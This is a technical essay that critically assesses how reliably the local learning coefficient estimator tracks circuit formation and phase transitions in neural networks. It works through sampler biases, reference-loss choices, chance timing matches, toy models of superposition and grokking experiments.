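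Hitchcock and Hoogland then compared five samplers. Plain SGLD gave accurate estimates at typical solutions and estimates that were too low at the most degenerate ones. In networks of 10 million parameters, its estimates were right on average at some step sizes, but a significant fraction of its chains diverged at those step sizes. The best sampler overall was RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, a variant that sets each parameter's step size based on the size of its recent gradients. It was accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and its estimates varied less. In the small networks, though, its estimates were consistently too high at typical solutions, and they have no explanation for this.

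These results are encouraging for large networks, but they cover only some kinds of degeneracy. In a deep linear network, the LLC is always half the number of directions that lead away from the set of perfect solutions. In other networks it can be lower. For example, the loss x⁴ has one such direction but an LLC of 1/4, and the benchmark contains nothing like it. We therefore don't know how accurate the samplers are in large networks when the LLC is lower than half that number of directions.

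### Scaling experiments that partly disagree with theory

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, estimated the LLC in three families of small models while making the problem steadily harder. One family, low-rank linear networks, multiplied a 100-dimensional input by two matrices whose product had rank at most r. Theory gives an LLC of −0.5r² + 100r, and the curve fitted to the estimates included the terms −0.429r² + 87.3r. The curve has the right shape, and Lakkapragada counts the result as a match, but those two terms together are 11 to 13 per cent below the theoretical value at every rank from 1 to 100.

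The disagreement was more serious for the polynomial models. A polynomial of degree d has d + 1 coefficients, and different coefficients always give a different function, so the LLC should be about d/2. The estimates were lower, and they fell further when Lakkapragada restricted the inputs to a narrower interval around zero. Lakkapragada attributes this to different polynomials becoming the same function on a short interval, which would create real degeneracy. This explanation cannot be right, because two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, and an interval contains infinitely many.

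The quadratic formula gives a better explanation. For inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, changing the coefficient of x¹⁰ by 1 raises the mean squared error of a perfect fit by only about 5 × 10⁻⁸. Lakkapragada used 500 data points and γ = 1, so with the standard β a direction needs a curvature of roughly 0.01 to add much to the estimate. Most of the coefficients would therefore look free even though they are not, and a narrower interval would make more of them look free. The degrees also went up to about 1,000, and 500 data points cannot determine all the coefficients of a polynomial that has more than 500. If the sampler used the same points, a correct estimate for such a polynomial could not exceed 250.

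In the autoencoders, which compress an input to r numbers and then reconstruct it, the estimate rose almost linearly with r (R² = 0.998). Lakkapragada found this surprising in such a degenerate model. No exact value is available for comparison, so the result isn't evidence for or against the estimator. One possible reason for the straight line is that each increase in r widened the narrowest layer, adding about 256 weights to the network.

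### Checkpoints that are not minima

All these tests placed the sampler at or near a minimum, but half-trained networks are usually not near one. Cai works out the estimate for a linear loss with gradient g. The sampler moves downhill until the spring stops it, so the draws have a lower average loss than the checkpoint, and the estimate is −τ²r²‖g‖². This is negative even though the loss has no curvature, and its magnitude grows with the square of nβ. A gentler slope can lower an estimate without making it negative. A rising LLC curve early in training may therefore mean only that the network is getting closer to a minimum.

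In an experiment with five small networks learning to recognise handwritten digits, Cai used one set of draws at each checkpoint and varied only the reference loss subtracted from the draws' average loss. The table gives the mean estimates over the five networks.

| Reference loss | Epoch 1 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at the checkpoint (standard) | −3,161.1 | 252.7 | 373.4 |
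| Lowest loss among the draws | 235.0 | 116.8 | 90.9 |
| Lowest loss among draws around the final network | 4,322.5 | 502.8 | 90.9 |

With the standard reference, the estimate was negative until the eighth epoch and then kept rising. With either of the other references, it fell from each checkpoint in the table to the next. Someone looking for when the network became more or less complex would reach opposite conclusions from the same draws, depending on the reference.

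Cai's preferred alternative does not use a reference loss. It multiplies the variance of the loss among the draws by τ², which gives the same coefficient at a true minimum in the limit of large τ. With a correction for small-batch noise, this estimate fell from 1,385 to 180 and then rose to 228. A slope still distorts the estimate by the same amount, τ²r²‖g‖², but upwards.

Ji and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing the loss with a measure of how far a modified network's predictions depart from the checkpoint's own, which makes every checkpoint an exact minimum. The estimate then describes how freely the parameters can vary without altering the network's current predictions, whether or not those predictions are accurate.

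### Chains that wander or diverge

Negative estimates can also occur at a true minimum if the sampler moves to a region of lower loss. Lau and colleagues suggest smaller steps, a shorter chain or a stronger pull toward the minimum, but the first two risk exploring too little and the third can outweigh the loss. In their experiments with an image classifier, they removed negative and diverging runs by hand and report that these were too rare to change the curves.

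Theory gives reasons to expect divergence. The usual proofs that SGLD converges assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that this assumption fails in any linear network with two or more layers, where the loss is a polynomial of degree twice the number of layers. An earlier theorem implies that a basic Langevin sampler diverges on such losses. The samplers still give useful local estimates in practice, and nobody has explained why.

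A chain that overflows is easy to notice. Hitchcock and Hoogland estimated the LLC of single attention heads in a four-layer transformer and found that plain SGLD with too large a step could return plausible but inaccurate values without obvious warning. The RMSProp variant returned no number when the step was too large, and on the deep linear networks it gave impossible values, far above half the number of parameters. They consider this an advantage because users who don't know the true answer can still tell that the settings are wrong.

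Lau and colleagues obtained very similar estimates from ten training runs of a small transformer, which is good evidence that the procedure is stable. But repeating the measurement does not reveal every error, because settings that miss shallow directions will miss them in every run.

### Whether the ordering is right when the values are not

Lau and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot calibrate estimates for networks whose true coefficients are unknown, so they rely on relative values. They hold the sampler's settings fixed, vary one thing about the network or its training, and see whether the estimate goes up or down. A test of how the LLC scales also needs only relative values. For example, *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) checks whether the final estimate for networks trained on modular addition rises linearly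 with the modulus and with the width of the hidden layer, as its theory predicts.

Hitchcock and Hoogland provide some direct evidence that relative values can be trusted. They took pairs of deep linear networks with different true coefficients and counted how often the estimates ranked them correctly. The RMSProp variant, and a similar one based on Adam, ordered the pairs well over a wide range of step sizes, including some too small to give accurate values. The known biases also seem fairly harmless when comparing values. Plain SGLD underestimates the coefficient at the most degenerate solutions, and the RMSProp variant overestimates it at less degenerate ones, so both should exaggerate the difference between two such solutions of the same network without reversing it.

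But this was an easier task than comparing checkpoints. In the 10-million-parameter class, for example, layer widths ranged from 500 to 2,000, so many pairs must have had very different coefficients. Two neighbouring checkpoints from one training run may differ by much less, and neither is necessarily at a minimum. That can affect which one gets the higher estimate. In Cai's digit experiment, the choice of reference loss alone decided whether the estimate for epoch 100 was above or below the estimate for epoch 40.

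Even at exact minima with perfect sampling, the estimator can rank two networks in the wrong order. Suppose network A has one direction with curvature 100 and two free directions, while network B has three directions with curvature 1. Their true coefficients are 0.5 and 1.5. With r = 1 and τ = 0.01, the quadratic formula gives 0.25 for A and 0.015 for B, so A looks far more complex. The ranking becomes correct once τ exceeds about 0.49, and by τ = 1,000 both estimates are nearly exact. Using the same τ for both networks therefore doesn't ensure that they are ranked correctly.

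Fixed settings are also a problem because the right step size depends, as Lau and colleagues found, on the local geometry as well as the size of the network. A value chosen at one checkpoint may therefore be too large or too small at another. Tuning each checkpoint separately would fix this but introduce differences unrelated to the network. I would trust an ordering only if it holds across a reasonable range of nβ, γ and step sizes, and if the checkpoints are close enough to minima that the choice of reference loss makes little difference.

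## Deciding in advance what counts as agreement

Even if the estimates are sound, the LLC curve of a training run will have several bends, and a network learns many things at different times, so some bend will usually lie near some change in the network. A match is therefore stronger evidence if the researchers specified, before they saw the curve, which event it should match, how closely and in which direction.

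### Four kinds of agreement

Agreement in value means the estimate equals a number derived from theory. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) derives such numbers for a tiny network that squeezes six features into two dimensions and then reconstructs them. Its solutions arrange the features as the corners of a regular polygon, and the LLC is 7 for the pentagon and 8.5 for the hexagon. An estimate can clearly fail this test, but passing it does not identify the solution, because a variant of the pentagon with one positive bias has the same LLC as the hexagon.

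Some tests of an estimate's value check only how it scales, which is much easier to get right. Cullen and colleagues ran such a test on modular addition. Their formula for a network with K hidden units and modulus p is ½K(3p − 1), and the network has 3pK weights. At p = 53, the modulus in their main experiment, the formula is within 1 per cent of half the number of weights, so counting weights predicts almost the same linear growth.

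The estimate agrees in timing if it changes when the circuit forms, and in ranking if it puts components or solutions in the right order. Ji and colleagues require both and measure each with rank correlations, so agreement in their test is a matter of degree. A good ranking can simply reflect component size. An MLP block has far more parameters than an attention head, so if the blocks also matter more to the task, any measure that grows with size will correctly rank them above the heads. Comparing heads only with other heads removes this explanation.

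Specificity means that the estimate doesn't jump when no circuit forms. Without it, agreement in timing is weak evidence, since a curve that jumps every few thousand steps is bound to jump around the time a circuit forms. Timing and specificity matter most to anyone who hopes to use the LLC to detect circuits forming in a large model, where theory supplies no value to check and nobody knows the right ranking.

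### Which way the coefficient should move

"The LLC changed" is a weak prediction because the curve is rarely still. Naming a direction makes it stronger. For Bayesian learning, the free energy formula, F ≈ nL + λ log n, gives these directions:

| Competing solutions | Loss | Predicted LLC |
|---|---|---|
| A rough one gives way to a more accurate one | Falls | Rises |
| A complex one gives way to a simpler one that fits equally well | Constant | Falls |
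| One is both more accurate and simpler | – | No switch, because it wins from the start |

In the third row, the better solution has the lower free energy at every sample size, to leading order, so the posterior never favours the other solution. The first row is the standard Bayesian transition. Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern in ordinary training and call it "opposing staircases", because each drop in the loss came with a jump in the estimated LLC.

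The second row covers grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and learns to answer unseen ones correctly only much later. Cullen and colleagues predict that the LLC falls from the memorising solution to the generalising one. But the two leading terms favour the simpler solution at every sample size, so they don't explain why the network memorises first. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues make the same point in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) and note that lower-order terms could account for such a transition.

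Suppose the free energy of each solution also includes a constant c. The two solutions have equal losses, but the memorising solution's LLC is higher by 10 and the general solution's constant is higher by 50, perhaps because the prior gives its neighbourhood little weight. The posterior then favours memorising until log n reaches 5, at about 150 examples. Bayesian learning can therefore include falls in the LLC, but the loss and the LLC are not enough to predict when they occur.

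The labels "memorising" and "generalising" do not determine whether the LLC should rise or fall either. Carroll and colleagues trained transformers to solve regression problems from examples in the prompt, with every problem taken from a fixed set of M tasks. For intermediate M, the networks first approached a general method and later specialised in the M tasks, which is the reverse of grokking. Carroll and colleagues expected the specialised solution to have a lower LLC than the general one when M is small, and a higher LLC when M is larger. This is a better prediction than "the LLC will change" because it includes where the sign of the difference should flip. The estimates did cross this way, but they unexpectedly stopped rising above M = 32.

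A prediction must also name the checkpoints it compares. The theory of grokking compares two solutions, but the measured curve also includes the path between them. In Cullen and colleagues' runs, the learning coefficient rises to a peak before it falls, so either the rise or the fall could count as agreement if the prediction is only for a change near the jump in test accuracy. For induction heads, which lower the loss as they form, the standard prediction is that the learning coefficient rises. Hoogland and colleagues found that it fell during part of that process, so a researcher who had committed to a rise would have to record the prediction as wrong.

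Random guessing has a 1 in 32 chance of getting the direction of five independent transitions all right, but it is too weak a baseline. An estimate can rise early in training merely because the network is approaching a minimum, so always predicting a rise may do well. A correctly predicted fall is therefore more informative than a correctly predicted rise.

### Dating a circuit

A timing test requires an estimate of when the circuit formed, which researchers can get in three main ways. A progress measure uses knowledge of the finished circuit to show how much of it exists at each checkpoint. Ablation shows when removing a component begins to hurt the model's performance. An attention score shows how strongly a head attends to the position that its role requires.

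A progress measure and test accuracy can give different dates for the same circuit because they record different events. Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a transformer that had learned modular addition and, according to *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), split its training into memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup. The circuit forms before the network removes what it memorised, so the progress measure can give the earlier date.

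Induction heads show how far the dates can spread. Given a sequence such as "A B … A", an induction head looks back to the first A and predicts B. It depends on a head in an earlier layer, called a previous-token head, that marks each position with the token before it. Hoogland and colleagues tracked this circuit with several measures, including

- a composition score, for how strongly the later head reads from the directions the earlier head writes to;
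- a previous-token score, for the earlier head's attention to the preceding token;
- a prefix-matching score, for the later head's attention to the first A;
- an in-context learning score, which is the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th.

In their language model, the heads began to compose between steps 900 and 6,500. The previous-token score rose from step 6,500 to 17,000, and the prefix-matching score from 8,500 to 17,000. Even with a single score, one must choose which step in the rise to use, since the previous-token rise ends at 2.6 times the step number where it starts.

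Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, explain why there is no single obvious point in training when the circuit forms. They trained small transformers while making parts of the circuit behave correctly from the start, which they call clamping. This separated three parts: finding and passing on the previous token, matching the current token to an earlier one, and copying the answer. The models learned each part smoothly when the other two were already in place. The loss seems to drop suddenly because the three parts have to develop together.

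They also found that ablation can miss heads that work. Removing the strongest induction head from a trained network reduced accuracy by only about 1 per cent, and removing any other had almost no effect. Yet the strongest head achieved 98 per cent accuracy when it was the only one left in its layer. Ablating heads one at a time would therefore give no date for most of them. Switching off all the other heads in the layer shows what each can do alone.

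In large models, the spacing of saved checkpoints limits how precisely any method can date a circuit's formation. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, dates an induction head to the first checkpoint where its attention to the right position is at least 50 times a uniform baseline. For one head in Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters, the ratio was 3.9 after 1.1 billion tokens of training text and 172 at the next checkpoint examined, after 6.3 billion, so it could have crossed 50 anywhere in that sixfold range. A measure of how many dimensions the head's output spreads over had already jumped tenfold by 0.5 billion tokens.

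The heads that make up a circuit can also change during training. In the three models that Xu studied, the first heads to pass the induction test and those that passed it at the end of training formed two groups, and only about a third of all the heads in them belonged to both. A researcher who traces only the final heads backwards could therefore conclude that the circuit formed later than it did. Attention scores can also mislead, because some heads lost their induction pattern but still mattered when Xu ablated them.

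### Matches by chance

Take a training run from step 100 to step 50,000 on a logarithmic axis, which is 2.7 decades long. Place four stage boundaries on it at random, and say that an event matches if any boundary lies within 0.1 decade of it, a factor of about 1.26 either way. That window is only an illustration, since the field has no standard one. Each boundary has a chance of 0.2/2.7, or 7.4 per cent, of landing close enough. The chance that at least one of the four does is

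1 − (1 − 0.074)⁴ ≈ 26 per cent.

Doubling the window raises this to 47 per cent. Using more events also makes an accidental match more likely. With three well-separated events, such as the dates from three different scores, the chance that at least one matches is 63 per cent, but the chance that all three match is under 1 per cent. Reporting only the score that matched is therefore very weak evidence, whereas matching all three events named beforehand is strong evidence. Real boundaries are not scattered at random, and if they tend to fall in the same part of training as the circuit events, accidental matches will be more common than these figures suggest.

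Hoogland and colleagues look for changes anywhere within a stage. This is a looser criterion, because the stages cover the whole run and every change falls in one of them. In the example, the stage from step 900 to step 6,500 takes up 32 per cent of the axis. If five unrelated changes fell on that axis at random, at least one would land in this stage 85 per cent of the time. A sharper prediction would be that a particular circuit begins forming at the start of a stage and finishes by its end.

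The order of work adds to the problem, since Hoogland and colleagues set the boundaries before they searched for changes. Once the checkpoint spacing, the smoothing, the time axis and the tolerance for calling a slope flat are set, a program can place the boundaries without further judgement. But a researcher who knows where a boundary lies can search for a change by trying another score, head or threshold until something fits, even without intending to mislead. Hoogland and colleagues do report finding no significant change in the last stage of either network, so their search did not always find one.

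Searching afterwards is a weak test, though it is a sensible way to discover what a network learned and is how people would use the LLC on an unfamiliar model. Ji and colleagues avoided the problem by establishing their circuit with interventions alone. Another remedy is to explore freely in one training run, choose the scores and thresholds, and apply them unchanged to new runs.

### Controls

Running a test with several seeds guards against relying on one unusual run. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, changing the order in which the hardware adds numbers switched individual runs between grokking and not grokking, with no detectable change in the average rate of grokking. The results of a test should therefore include the share of runs in which the circuit formed and the share in which the LLC responded.

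Repeating the run with different seeds does not rule out coincidence, because the circuit and an unrelated bend in the LLC curve may both occur at about the same steps every time. Changing when the circuit forms is a stronger test. Singh and colleagues delayed induction heads by adding image classes to the task, which slowed the matching part of the circuit, or labels, which slowed the copying part. If the change in the LLC is delayed by the same amount as the circuit, coincidence is much less likely, although a harder task may also delay other learning.

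Researchers can test whether a change in the LLC is specific to a circuit by training models in which that circuit cannot form. An induction circuit of this kind needs two layers, so a one-layer transformer should lack the LLC change attributed to the circuit. Runs in which a circuit could form but doesn't are also useful. *Less is More* (2025) includes such runs in a study of a different geometric quantity, the local dimension of a model's activations. On the training data, that dimension dropped markedly in the runs that grokked.

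Researchers should fix the sampler's settings before the comparison begins. Ji and colleagues chose theirs using six of Pythia-1B's 154 checkpoints and left those six out of the statistics. Hoogland and colleagues also reused the same batches and random noise at every checkpoint. This makes the curve smoother, but any peculiarity of those batches affects every estimate, so smoothness is not evidence of accuracy.

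If the LLC and the ablation effects are measured on the same examples, an oddity in those examples can shift both. Measuring again on a second, independent set of inputs addresses this risk. Ji and colleagues repeated their measurements on a fresh batch for the 26 components in the circuit and seven others chosen at random as controls.

Comparing the LLC with baseline measures shows whether it adds anything. The loss, the size of the weights and the Hessian trace (a standard measure of curvature) are all easier to obtain. If one of them changes at the same step as the LLC, the LLC's agreement with the known circuit may be real, but the LLC may still be unnecessary.

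Finally, two quantities that both drift during training will correlate even if they are unrelated. Ji and colleagues therefore correlate the changes between neighbouring checkpoints as well as the values themselves. They also check whether a component's geometry follows its own ablation effect more closely than the ablation effect of another component picked at random. To estimate the uncertainty, they resample blocks of 16 consecutive checkpoints, because neighbouring checkpoints are too alike to count as separate observations. Their 148 checkpoints make only about nine such blocks.

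## Testing on toy models of superposition

A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Researchers at Anthropic introduced a toy model of superposition in 2022. The model suits a first test because a plot of its weights shows which solution it has reached, and Chen and colleagues derived the exact LLC of several of its solutions.

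### Six features in two dimensions

The network computes ReLU(WᵀWx + b) and is trained to reproduce its input x, a list of six numbers called features. The matrix W compresses them to two numbers, and its transpose Wᵀ expands those back to six. The vector b adds a constant bias to each output, and the ReLU sets negative results to zero. W has 12 entries and b has six, so the network has 18 parameters.

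Chen and colleagues used the sparsest data possible. Each input has exactly one active feature, chosen at random, with a value μ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The loss is the average squared error, summed over the six outputs.

Each feature i has its own column Wᵢ of the matrix, which one can draw as an arrow in the plane. If feature j is active with value μ, output i is

ReLU(μ Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bᵢ).

Ideally this equals μ when i = j and zero otherwise. Two arrows at least 90° apart have a dot product of zero or less, so with a bias of zero the ReLU removes any interference between them. Arrows less than 90° apart interfere, but a negative bias can remove some of the interference.

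Four arrows of length 1 fit at right angles, forming a square that reproduces four features perfectly. The other two features have no arrow. Each is active in a sixth of the inputs, with an average squared value of 1/3 when active, so losing it adds 1/18, or about 0.056, to the loss.

A pentagon represents a fifth feature but introduces some interference. Its arrows have length 1.17 and its biases are −0.28. When a feature has value 1, its own output is 1.09 and each neighbouring output is 0.14 instead of zero. In the hexagon, all six features have arrows of length 1.32 and biases of −0.62. A feature with value 1 has an output of 1.13 and produces 0.25 in each neighbouring output, while any value below 0.35 comes out as zero. The average error per represented feature is about three times the pentagon's, but the total loss is lower because no feature is missing.

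Chen and colleagues catalogued 18 families of solutions with six features. The families differ in their number of corners and in two kinds of bias. An output without an arrow can have a bias of 1/12, the average value of its feature, which is the best constant prediction. A corner can also have a bias so negative that its output is always zero, even though the network has an arrow for that feature. The table gives four of the solutions, with the standard deviation of each estimate across sampling chains.

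| Solution | Loss | Exact LLC | Estimated LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.1111 | unknown | 5.3 ± 0.04 |
| Pentagon | 0.06874 | 7 | 7.7 ± 0.9 |
| Pentagon with one constant guess | 0.06180 | 8.5 | 9.9 ± 1.3 |
| Hexagon | 0.04819 | 8.5 | 9.0 ± 0.6 |

### Where the exact values come from

For the pentagon and hexagon, the LLC is half the number of independent directions in which the loss rises. Rotating all the arrows together never changes the loss, because the outputs depend only on the arrows' lengths and the angles between them. The loss can therefore rise in at most 17 of the 18 directions. At the hexagon it rises quadratically in all 17, so the LLC is 8.5.

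At the pentagon, the sixth feature's output is off. Its bias can take any negative value, and its arrow can point anywhere as long as it is short enough to keep that output off and not disturb the others. The arrow's two coordinates and the bias are therefore free, which leaves 14 constrained directions and an LLC of 7. Moving to the hexagon fixes these three parameters and raises the LLC by 3/2.

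The constant guess fixes the same three parameters, since the sixth arrow must have length zero and its bias must be exactly 1/12. The LLC therefore rises from 7 to 8.5 again, even though the network has learned only the sixth feature's average size and its output still doesn't depend on whether that feature is active.

The method fails for the square. At exactly 90 degrees and with zero bias, tilting an arrow one way creates interference and tilting it the other way does not, so the second derivatives of the loss depend on the direction of approach. The theory assumes a smoother loss. With four features, Chen and colleagues obtained 4, 4.5, 5 or 5.5 for the square, depending on which side they approached it from. With six features, they had only estimates.

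Their estimates for the three solutions with known values are 6 to 17 per cent too high. One possible reason is that they discarded any sampling chain in which more than 5 per cent of the draws had a lower loss than the starting point. This removes chains that moved to a better solution, but it also tends to remove low estimates. The estimates are still accurate enough to distinguish the square from the pentagon and the pentagon from the hexagon. The estimates for the two solutions with an LLC of 8.5 differ by 0.9, which is within the spread between chains.

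### The transition in the Bayesian posterior

The exact values allow a numerical prediction about Bayesian learning. The pentagon has the lower LLC and the hexagon the lower loss, so by the free energy formula the posterior should move from one to the other as the number of examples n grows. Using only the loss and the LLC, the two free energies are equal when

0.02055 n = 1.5 log n,

which gives n ≈ 445. Chen and colleagues predicted about 600 because they also included a constant for the prior, which was a standard normal distribution over all 18 parameters. This prior makes a solution less likely the larger its weights are, and adds half the sum of their squares to the free energy. That comes to 6.38 for the hexagon and at least 3.62 for the pentagon. With the difference of 2.75 on the right-hand side, the equation gives n = 601.

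Chen and colleagues tested the prediction by sampling from the posterior. For each value of n, they generated ten datasets and ran six chains on each from random starting points, keeping 3,000 draws per dataset. A program classified each draw by the number of corners in the shape its arrows made and the number of positive biases. They then inspected clusters of draws to check that these labels matched the real solutions. The most common solution changed from the pentagon to the hexagon between n = 600 and n = 700.

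The change was in the predicted direction, but the close numerical match is less convincing than it looks. The paper defines the probability of an input with a factor of ½ in front of the squared error, which the sampler reportedly used, but the losses in the prediction omit the ½. Including it halves the difference in loss and moves the predicted transition to about 1,317 examples, or about 1,010 without the prior's constant. At n = 650, the formula would then give odds of more than 300 to 1 for the pentagon.

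The sampler's code may also have left out the ½, in which case 601 is the right prediction. If it didn't, terms missing from the prediction must account for a difference of about 6 in free energy. That is possible, since the constant leaves out how steeply the loss rises around each solution and how much of the prior the pentagon's free directions cover. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such terms are poorly understood. Even without the problem of the ½, an error of 1 in the constant would move the transition by about 55 examples. The experiment is good evidence that the posterior puts more weight on the simpler polygon when data are scarce, but it cannot confirm that the difference in LLC is exactly 1.5.

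Other versions of the experiment also agree with the theory. With five features, the posterior moved from the square to the pentagon. With four, where the square has zero loss, the square had the highest posterior probability at every sample size. However, the theory can be checked this way only at some sample sizes. Below about 400 examples, many draws did not clearly belong to any known polygon, and at 4,000 most chains stayed near the solution where they started.

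### What happens in ordinary training

Chen and colleagues next trained the network by stochastic gradient descent on 1,000 examples. They started it near a square, with a little noise, so that it would pass through several solutions. In about a quarter of the 30 seeds it moved from one solution to another, and each time the loss stepped down and the estimated LLC stepped up. One run started near a square with one corner switched off and two constant guesses, reached a square with one constant guess, and ended at a pentagon.

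In a second experiment they trained 400 networks, starting from posterior draws for only 100 examples. These draws were scattered over many rough solutions. The losses levelled off at values in their catalogue, and plateaus with lower loss generally had higher estimated LLCs. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* describes a similar pattern over 25 seeds in a network that learns to move towards a goal. The estimated LLC rose rapidly whenever the network's behaviour changed from one phase to the next.

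These rises are unlikely to occur just because the network is still descending to a minimum, since one can compare plateaus, where the network has nearly stopped changing. The arrows also provide an independent record of what the network has learned at each plateau.

The sampler causes a different problem. Many estimates at the most degenerate squares were negative because the chains moved to solutions with lower loss. Chen and colleagues argue that the order of the estimates is still correct. But a chain that starts at a high loss has further to fall, so this error alone would give high-loss plateaus the lowest estimates, and could make the estimates rise in steps even if the true LLC stayed the same.

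The estimates at catalogued solutions help to rule this out. Chen and colleagues chose the step size separately for each group of solutions with similar loss, using steps 20 to 2,000 times smaller than during training, and removed the chains that escaped. The estimates still rose from about 4.1 for the first solution in the example run to 5.8 for the second and 7.7 for the pentagon. The staircase therefore seems to be real, at least at its upper end. The estimates are less certain among the rougher squares, where standard deviations are often close to 1 and neighbouring solutions differ by only about 0.5.

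Gradient descent never moved from the pentagon to the hexagon, the transition that Chen and colleagues had studied most closely in the posterior. Once the pentagon's sixth output is off for every input and its arrow is short, small changes to its arrow or bias don't affect the loss. The gradient for those three parameters is then exactly zero, so gradient descent leaves them unchanged even though a sixth arrow would help. A Bayesian posterior covers both solutions and can shift its weight between them without following a path.

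For this reason, Chen and colleagues propose a link in one direction only. Their Bayesian antecedent hypothesis is that whenever training moves from one solution to another, the posterior makes the same move at some sample size. They checked this by plotting free energies for the transitions they had seen, and found a matching Bayesian transition for all but two, where the result was inconclusive. For example, the predicted sample size for the move from a square with one constant guess to a pentagon was about 380. This number is calculated from estimated coefficients, and is also subject to the uncertainty about the constants and the ½.

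Only one transition seen in training, from the pentagon to the pentagon with a constant guess, has an exact LLC at both ends. The LLC rises by 3/2 in this transition, but the network does not represent another feature.

### Runs where the pattern is weaker or reversed

Chen and colleagues chose the starting points and the data to make transitions easy to see. A critic of the claim tested it under other conditions and reported the results in a 2026 forum post. The critic trained a superposition model with two hidden dimensions from 20 seeds and looked for a jump in the effective rank of W, a measure of how many dimensions the weights use. In a clean run, the effective rank stayed near 1.81 and then jumped to 2.00, but only about a quarter of the seeds showed this pattern.

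In the clean runs, the estimated LLC was consistently higher at the jump than at randomly chosen points in the same run. But the features had emerged much earlier, around step 700. The LLC therefore responded to a late rearrangement of the weights and gave no comparable signal when the network first learned to represent the features. A regular polygon uses both dimensions equally and has an effective rank of 2, so the jump probably means that a lopsided arrangement became balanced. That is a real change in the solution, but a researcher using the LLC to find when the features appeared would have picked a step that was too late.

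The critic also varied the sparsity, the probability that a feature is off. At a sparsity of 0.3, the network kept two features and formed no superposition, so the LLC should have drifted little in this control. Instead, it drifted about three times as much over training as it did at 0.7, the standard setting. The critic concludes that this falsifies the claim that LLC drift tracks circuit formation.

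The result refutes the claim that any large movement of the LLC means superposition is forming. It is much weaker evidence about the opposing staircases, because Chen and colleagues compared plateaus, while drift includes every change in the estimate over a run, including those caused by an unfinished descent to a minimum. The control is also imperfect, since a network that learns to represent two features has still formed some structure.

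The size of the drift is also hard to compare between sparsities. Features are on 70 per cent of the time at a sparsity of 0.3 and 30 per cent at 0.7, so errors in reproducing a given feature count about 2.3 times as often at 0.3, which makes the loss steeper. With the same sampler settings, steeper directions can add more to the estimate even if the true LLC is the same. This might account for much of the threefold difference.

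The data also differ from those of Chen and colleagues. Each feature is active 30 per cent of the time, so an input often has several active features, whereas the exact polygon solutions assume only one. The post has a single author, and nobody seems to have repeated its sparsity comparison. Its finding about seeds has more support, because Chen and colleagues also saw transitions in only about a quarter of their runs, even with favourable starting points. A single clean curve from this model is therefore weak evidence of what usually happens.

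In another experiment the estimate moved in the opposite direction. *Dead-Direction Signatures* (2026) describes a model with six features and two hidden dimensions in which some features count more towards the loss than others. The model was trained with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter. At the main transition, around step 250, the loss dropped and the estimated LLC fell by a factor of 3.3, which the paper counts as a successful detection.

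The comparison is between step 250 and step 0, when the weights were still random. It does not involve two plateaus, so it does not contradict the values for the polygons. A slope at step 0 wouldn't explain the fall in the estimate, because with the standard estimator a slope lowers the estimate, which would make the starting value too low. The loss also fell, so the standard prediction was that the estimate would rise. The result the paper presents as a success would therefore fail a test that fixed the direction in advance.

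### More features and wider models

Regular polygons result from having two hidden dimensions and a handful of features. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the same kind of network with 10,000 features, about 50 of them active at a time. In narrow models, some features had substantial arrows and the rest had almost none, even though all features were equally common and equally important. As they increased the width, the number of represented features grew continuously until every feature had an arrow.

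They compared finished models of different widths and did not follow the LLC through training, so their result does not directly test the staircases. It suggests, though, that the staircases may be hard to see at scale. In the six-feature model, adding one feature removes a large part of the loss and fixes three of the 18 parameters. In a model with thousands of features, adding one more would change both the loss and the LLC by a tiny fraction, and many small steps at different times could look like a smooth curve.

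### Predicting how long a transition takes

If free energy governs which solution a network settles into, it might also determine how quickly the network gets there. Lakkapragada tested this idea with a hypothesis modeled on the Arrhenius law from chemistry, by which the rate of a reaction falls exponentially with the height of the energy barrier that the molecules must cross. The hypothesis relates the logarithm of the number of training steps between two solutions to the difference in their free energies, calculated from the loss and the estimated LLC.

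This does not test barriers. In the Arrhenius law, the rate depends on the height of the barrier between two valleys, which can be high or low for the same difference in depth. Lakkapragada had no method for estimating the height of a free-energy barrier and left that to future work.

For the superposition model, Lakkapragada trained 60 networks for 4,500 steps each and estimated the LLC at 100 checkpoints. A program smoothed the loss curve and marked a transition wherever the loss fell by at least a tenth of its total decrease. The fitted line of log time against free-energy difference sloped upwards with this method, but downwards with a simpler one that did no smoothing. The transition times also fell into three clusters, which Lakkapragada suspects came partly from the detection method. Lakkapragada calls the experiment inconclusive, which is fair because the sign of the slope depends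 on the detection method.

In the other experiment, Lakkapragada trained 500 networks to add two numbers modulo 53, using 40 per cent of the possible pairs. The analysis includes only the 168 networks that grokked. Larger drops in free energy were associated with shorter transitions, but the fit had a low R². If some of the other 332 networks would have grokked with more training, the analysis leaves out the slowest cases.

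Lakkapragada counts the downward slope as support for the hypothesis, but the paper's formula implies an upward slope. The formula defines the difference as the earlier free energy minus the later one, and the time grows exponentially with that difference, assuming the effective inverse temperature is positive as usual. It is therefore unclear which slope would have counted against the hypothesis. Neither experiment gives good reason to think that the LLC can predict when a network will change, even where it distinguishes the solutions before and after the change.

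## Testing on grokked modular addition

In modular addition, a network receives two numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and must return the remainder of a + b after division by p, where p is usually a prime. Small networks often grok this task. It suits a test of the LLC because researchers know the circuit in detail and can tell when it forms during training. Training accuracy also stays constant for a long stretch, during which the LLC estimate can still change.

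### The Fourier circuit

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer they had trained to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the possible input pairs. The transformer places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles.

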